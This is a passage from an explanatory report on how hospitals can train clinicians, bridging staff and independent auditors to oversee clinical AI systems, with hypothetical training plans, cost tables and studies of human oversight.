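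The two papers agree that clinicians should understand performance figures, and differ mainly over audits. Santangelo and colleagues have the better case on audits, because even a trained clinician sees too few patients to detect a decline in performance quickly. In the invented hospital, a doctor would need 69 weeks of her own cases to detect that the alert's sensitivity had fallen to 80%, and 13 years to detect the same drop in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of her patients.

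A practitioner can learn to read an audit that someone else has done, which takes much less training than producing one. One sample task in the paper on AI health literacy is to interpret an audit that found different sensitivities across racial groups.

Other authors also put evaluating AI tools ahead of building them. Gazquez-Garcia, Sánchez-Bocanegra and Sevillano (2025), in *AI in the Health Sector*, reviewed seven publications on the skills that health professionals need. Six recommended knowledge of AI fundamentals, three recommended the ability to evaluate AI tools, and only one mentioned programming. These counts don't measure which skills lead to better decisions.

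### Clinicians who specialize in AI

In *Understanding and training for the impact of large language models* (2024), McCoy, Ng and colleagues propose training "AI specialist-clinicians" alongside general clinicians. They compare the general clinician to a doctor who orders an MRI scan. She doesn't need to know much about the physics, but she must know when a scan will help, what the result means and when it could mislead her. The specialist is more like a radiologist, whom colleagues can ask which scan to order or what an unexpected result means.

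| | General clinician | AI specialist-clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Health data | Knows that records may be incomplete or unrepresentative | Cleans data and checks its quality |
| AI systems | Judges whether a system suits the patient; recognizes failures | Evaluates performance; designs trials; monitors systems; explains the figures to others |
| Language models | Writes suitable prompts; checks answers for invented facts | Tests how small changes to a prompt affect the answer; studies the effects on care |

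The specialist's column lists much of an auditor's work, but McCoy and colleagues also expect specialists to help develop models. Someone who has helped build a sepsis alert knows its weaknesses well but may be reluctant to conclude that it has failed. A hospital could have the same person fill both roles, as long as someone else audits the systems that person worked on.

### How the NHS divides staff by role

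Health Education England, which used to plan staff training in England's National Health Service, published a more detailed division. Its *Defining the archetypes* sorts people by what they do with AI, whatever their profession or seniority. "Shapers" set national rules, "Drivers" lead local strategy and purchasing, "Creators" develop systems, "Embedders" install and evaluate them, and "Users" work with them.

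The report illustrates these roles with fictional software that moves urgent chest X-rays up the radiologist's list. Embedders examine the existing evidence, decide whether the software needs a local test, run the test if so, and make sure staff know what to do if the software fails. Radiologists and radiographers, who are the Users, override the ranking when necessary and report suspected errors.

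Health Education England's *Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) education for specific workforce archetypes* recommends that Users concentrate on how AI affects their reasoning and on explaining its results to patients, and that Embedders study regulation, evidence, algorithms and bias in detail. It calls statistical literacy crucial only for Creators. Some Embedders are data scientists and will have it anyway, but others are computer technicians or clinicians. A hospital that adopts this scheme should specify how much statistics the person who runs the local test needs to know.

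The scheme also gives Embedders conflicting jobs. In the X-ray example, they advise on the purchase, install the software, train its users and evaluate it. If the software performs badly, they have to report that their own advice or installation may be to blame, a conflict that a separate auditor would not have.

*Role-Differentiated AI Competencies and Curriculum Implications for Health Professions Education* (2026), which draws on interviews with 13 experts, sets out competencies for users, developers and leaders, but not for auditors. A hospital that trained only these three groups would have to decide which of them should check the systems in use.

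### How much a user has to understand

How much training doctors want may depend on how they see their responsibility. Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians’ roles and necessary levels of understanding*, interviewed 15 German medical students about two hypothetical systems, one for surgery and one for kidney disease. Some students reasoned as "the one relying", who accepts that errors are unavoidable and is willing to use a system if studies and regulators have established that it reduces harm overall. Others reasoned as "the one controlling", who wants this evidence too, but also wants to understand how the system works in order to judge its advice for each patient. Some combined both views.

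The interviews record future doctors' opinions and do not establish which approach is safer. As with overrides, the safer approach depends on whether the doctor knows something about the patient that the system does not. Even a doctor who controls the decision may gain little from a detailed account of the algorithm, since explanations did not keep biased models from misleading clinicians.

A doctor who relies on the system depends on an audit even more than a doctor who controls it. If nobody has tested the system on her hospital's patients, she may be relying on performance figures from a hospital where it works better.

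Physicians in focus groups described in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said they needed to try an AI tool themselves before using it in patient care. Doing so can teach them how the tool behaves, but little about how accurate it is. If a doctor tries 20 cases and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

### A training plan for 2,000 clinicians

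A hypothetical hospital with 2,000 clinicians could combine these proposals as follows.

| Part | Who takes it | Hours each | Content | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common core | Everyone | 1 | What the hospital's systems are for; what their performance figures mean for a patient; how to report a fault | Explain to a patient what an alert means, and what its absence means |
| User's module | 2,000 clinicians | 3 | Inputs and limits of the system they use; practice with correct and wrong advice | New cases with correct and wrong advice, scored separately |
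| Auditor's module | 3 auditors | 400, including the core | Statistics of medical tests; monitoring; how the hospital treats patients and records data | Find planted faults in data sets without reporting faults that are not there |
| Bridging module | 10 clinicians | 80, including the core | Reading audits; reviewing charts; investigating reports from the wards | Turn a ward report into a question that data can answer; explain an audit result to ward staff |

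Users would spend two of their three hours on practice cases with explanations and the last hour on a 12-case test. Those who work with language models could take a different test. The paper on AI health literacy suggests giving clinicians an AI-written note and asking them to find at least two invented details that could affect the patient's care. A clinician who fails would get more practice and a second attempt.

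The 400 hours of auditor training are for hospital recruits who already have a degree in statistics or a similar subject. They could spend 160 hours on the evaluation of medical systems and 120 learning how the hospital works, partly by following patients' records with doctors and nurses. They would spend the other 120 hours on a supervised audit, since the audits at Stanford took 115 hours on average.

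For the auditor's test, the hospital could prepare 12 data sets. Five would contain a fault, such as a laboratory code that the system cannot read or a low sensitivity in one subgroup. Five would contain only chance differences. The last two would have too few cases to support a conclusion, and the correct answer would be to say so. The examiners must also check that a good analysis can find the planted faults, because otherwise a competent auditor could fail through bad luck.

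The bridging clinicians would help auditors choose outcomes and interpret errors, and help colleagues understand the results. The paper on AI health literacy argues that people should also have to show competence before approving systems for a hospital. Members of the hospital's AI committee could take the bridging module for this purpose. For ten members, that would add 800 hours of training.

### What each option costs

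The next table compares the training hours, which are also invented.

| Option | Hours | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours for every clinician | 40,000 | Nobody has the data and working time for an audit |
| 4 hours for every clinician | 8,000 | Slow declines, missed cases and differences between subgroups |
| 400 hours for each of 3 auditors | 1,200 | Wrong advice at the bedside; the medical meaning of errors |
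| 4 hours for every clinician, plus 3 auditors | 9,200 | Clinical input to audits; someone to follow up ward reports |
| The same, plus 80 hours for each of 10 bridging clinicians | 10,000 | Time, authority and independence |

The last option takes a quarter as many hours as the first. The 30,000 hours saved would be enough for 60,000 appointments at two an hour. The comparison doesn't depend much on the figure of 400 hours for each auditor. If each of the three auditors needed a year of full-time study instead, or about 1,600 hours, the whole plan would still take only 13,600 hours.

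The choice between 4 and 20 hours of training for users is much less certain. Nobody has shown that 4 hours is enough, and the Lahore trials did not measure how much a 20-hour course helps. If a trial showed that 20 hours of practice in judging advice prevented many more errors than 4, the extra time could be worthwhile, but that would not be a reason to teach every clinician to audit.

The plan also requires training beyond the first round. If every clinician uses two more systems and needs an hour of practice with each, this adds 4,000 hours. Santangelo and colleagues recommend training staff before they get access to a system and again after important updates. UCLPartners' *Implication of AI on the NHS Workforce* (2026) also recommends a shift from one-off training to "continuous capability building". One hour of refresher training a year for each clinician would take 2,000 hours, and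 training a replacement for an auditor who leaves would take another 400.

The auditors' salaries will cost more than their training. Three full-time auditors work about 4,800 hours a year. Lu and colleagues estimated that a repeat audit takes 75 hours, so if the hospital has 20 systems and audits each one annually in a single department, the audits take 1,500 hours. That leaves 3,300 hours for testing new systems, keeping control charts and investigating reports. A system that several departments use may need an audit in each, so three auditors could soon be too few.

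### Who can fill the bridging role

Clinical informaticians, who specialize in health data and software, already do part of this work in hospitals. Many are also doctors or nurses. They know how information gets into the patient record and how an alert fits into the working day. Garvey and colleagues point out that accredited programs in clinical informatics teach people to develop, introduce and manage AI tools, but do not cover what ordinary users need. Informaticians may therefore need extra preparation to teach colleagues. They should not audit alerts that they set up.

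Medical physicists could also train as auditors. They already test scanners and radiotherapy machines before first use on patients and regularly afterward, so they are familiar with measurement error and with taking a faulty machine out of service. This experience suits them to auditing software that reads images. They usually know less about wards and laboratory records, so they would need help from a nurse or doctor to investigate a sepsis alert.

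A pharmacist could fill the role for software that recommends drugs, and a senior nurse for an early-warning system. Both need to recognize when a complaint from a ward could point to a wider fault, and to know what to ask the auditor. They don't need to be able to calculate how many patients an audit requires.

Such people may be hard to find. Health Education England says that many Embedder roles are not yet common in health care, and that the NHS will have to create jobs and training programs for them. It also recommends funded time and flexible training for existing clinical staff. In the plan for 2,000 clinicians, if each bridging clinician spent one day a week on the role, ten of them would take the equivalent of two full-time staff away from the wards, and the hospital would have to replace that time.

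### What a small hospital can do

A hospital with 100 clinicians can give each of them the same four hours of training, but it would have trouble keeping an auditor busy. If it has four AI systems and each takes 100 hours a year to audit and monitor, the work comes to 400 hours, or a quarter of a full-time job. Twelve such hospitals could share three auditors, and each would pay for only 100 of the auditors' 1,200 training hours.

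Sharing auditors would also give them more data. If each of the 12 hospitals has a tenth of the invented hospital's patients, one hospital alone would need more than five years to measure the sepsis alert's sensitivity in a small subgroup. Pooling data from all 12 would cut this to about 23 weeks, provided that the alert works similarly in all of them. If it misses far more cases in one hospital than in the other 11, the cause may well be local, such as a different laboratory code. An auditor with data from only that hospital might think the system itself was poor.

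The shared auditors would know less about each hospital than its own staff, so every hospital should keep at least one bridging clinician who can obtain the data, organize the chart review and explain local practice. Each hospital also needs someone on site who can suspend a system between the auditors' visits.

Several papers support some form of shared work. *From Agents to Governance* (2026) includes an AI steering committee in its framework but acknowledges that this may be feasible only at well-funded academic centers, not at community hospitals. *The New Gravity* (2026) proposes standard procedures for continuous audits and joint laboratories where academic centers and industry would develop shared test data. For mental health care, *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (2026) calls on professional organizations to maintain evidence summaries and questions to ask before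 buying a tool. Small practices could use these without employing a statistician.

A small hospital can also pay an outside firm for an audit. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (Rebocho, Marques and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 documents and found support both for internal audits, which can lead directly to changes, and for independent external ones, which can increase trust. It found no agreed guidance on which roles an audit team must include or how often to repeat an audit, so the hospital has to settle both in the contract. The hospital should ask for the counts behind each percentage, and for the code if the firm will share it, so that another auditor can repeat the analysis.

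The hospital can get some of the evidence from the supplier before it pays for an audit. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) recommends that clinicians ask for a statement of the system's intended use, test results for subgroups, a monitoring plan and a procedure for switching the system off. The hospital can use these documents to rule out a plainly unsuitable product, but it still needs a local test.

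### Time and authority

Santangelo and colleagues argue that users have meaningful control over a system only if they have enough competence, time, information and authority, and a workable alternative to following its advice. Training provides only the competence and some of the information.

Over a year, clinicians need much more time to check alerts than to take the course. If a clinician spends five minutes checking each of the invented hospital's 140 weekly sepsis alerts, the checks take about 600 hours a year. That is about 12 hours for each of the 50 clinicians who use the alert, or three times the length of the user's training. If a hospital pays for the course but leaves no time for the checks, its trained clinicians may accept or dismiss alerts without checking them.

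Checking everything can be a poor use of that time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that had graded students' tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they focused on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses.

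The workshops were small and did not measure how many errors each approach caught, but they suggest that audits could help train users. If an audit finds a pattern in the errors, such as false alarms on blurred brain scans, users can spend their limited time where errors are most likely.

Users and auditors have to get their authority from the hospital's rules. Users need permission to override a recommendation without justifying themselves to a manager each time. Auditors need the right to take their findings directly to the committee that can suspend a system, because an unwelcome result could wait for months if they have to go through the department that bought it.

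### An experiment with recruiters and lenders

Even overseers who know that a system is biased may do little about it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied this in hiring and lending in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In 2023, they had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants. The participants did timed sums, which stood for performance at work, and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. The researchers trained AI models on the results to predict how well an applicant would do.

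One version of the AI used gender and nationality, strongly favoring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version ignored both. The researchers asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third decided without AI, a third had advice from the fair version and a third from the discriminatory one. Participants knew which version they had, and the researchers had warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

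Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to prefer women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the discriminatory AI, they preferred men instead and became less likely to choose Italians.

Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, the human decision-makers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they were not following it blindly. Their preferences for certain types of applicant affected their choices equally with and without the AI. They therefore didn't filter out the AI's bias, and they added some of their own.

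Participants also had a financial reason to ignore the warning, because their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed and they earned nothing extra for being fair. The experiment cannot show whether they would have resisted the discriminatory AI if fairness had affected their pay.

Gaudeul and colleagues later held interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment. The participants saw themselves as representing their employer and said they would put the company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent a profession, and the findings may not apply to doctors, who have duties to patients that recruiters do not have to applicants.

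A hospital can still create similar pressures. If it judges a ward by how quickly staff respond to alerts, a nurse has a reason to act on an alert even when she doubts it. If it measures only the number of patients seen, she has a reason not to check whether an alert is right. Teaching her that the system works less well for some patients may achieve little unless the hospital's targets also allow her to use that knowledge.

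### Keeping auditors independent

Laux warns that if developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors may go easy on them to get the next contract. He suggests rotating auditors so that none of them depends on one client for long. But rotation can interrupt the experience auditors need to become good at their work, so he proposes combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

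The same problem can arise inside a hospital. An employee who audits a sepsis alert may work for the manager who chose it, or have lunch every day with the team that installed it. The hospital can reduce this pressure by having auditors report to someone outside the departments that buy and run the systems.

The three auditors in the plan could also rotate among the systems. If each of the 20 systems got a new auditor every three years, about seven would change auditors each year. A first audit at Stanford took about 40 hours more than the estimate for a repeat. If the new auditor had to start from scratch each time, rotation would add about 280 hours of work a year, or 6% of the auditors' working time. It would take less time if they shared their code, but then an error in the code could pass from one auditor to the next.

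For the most dangerous systems, all three auditors could analyze the same data separately and then compare results. Laux notes that groups can correct individuals' mistakes but can also reinforce them, and that two people are usually too few to gain much. Data processing and analysis took about 48 hours in each Stanford audit, so two more analyses would take about 96 hours. Separate analyses protect against one auditor's mistake or favoritism, but not against pressure from an employer they all share. A hospital could therefore have an outside auditor check these systems every few years, and let its safety committee, not the supplier, choose the auditor.
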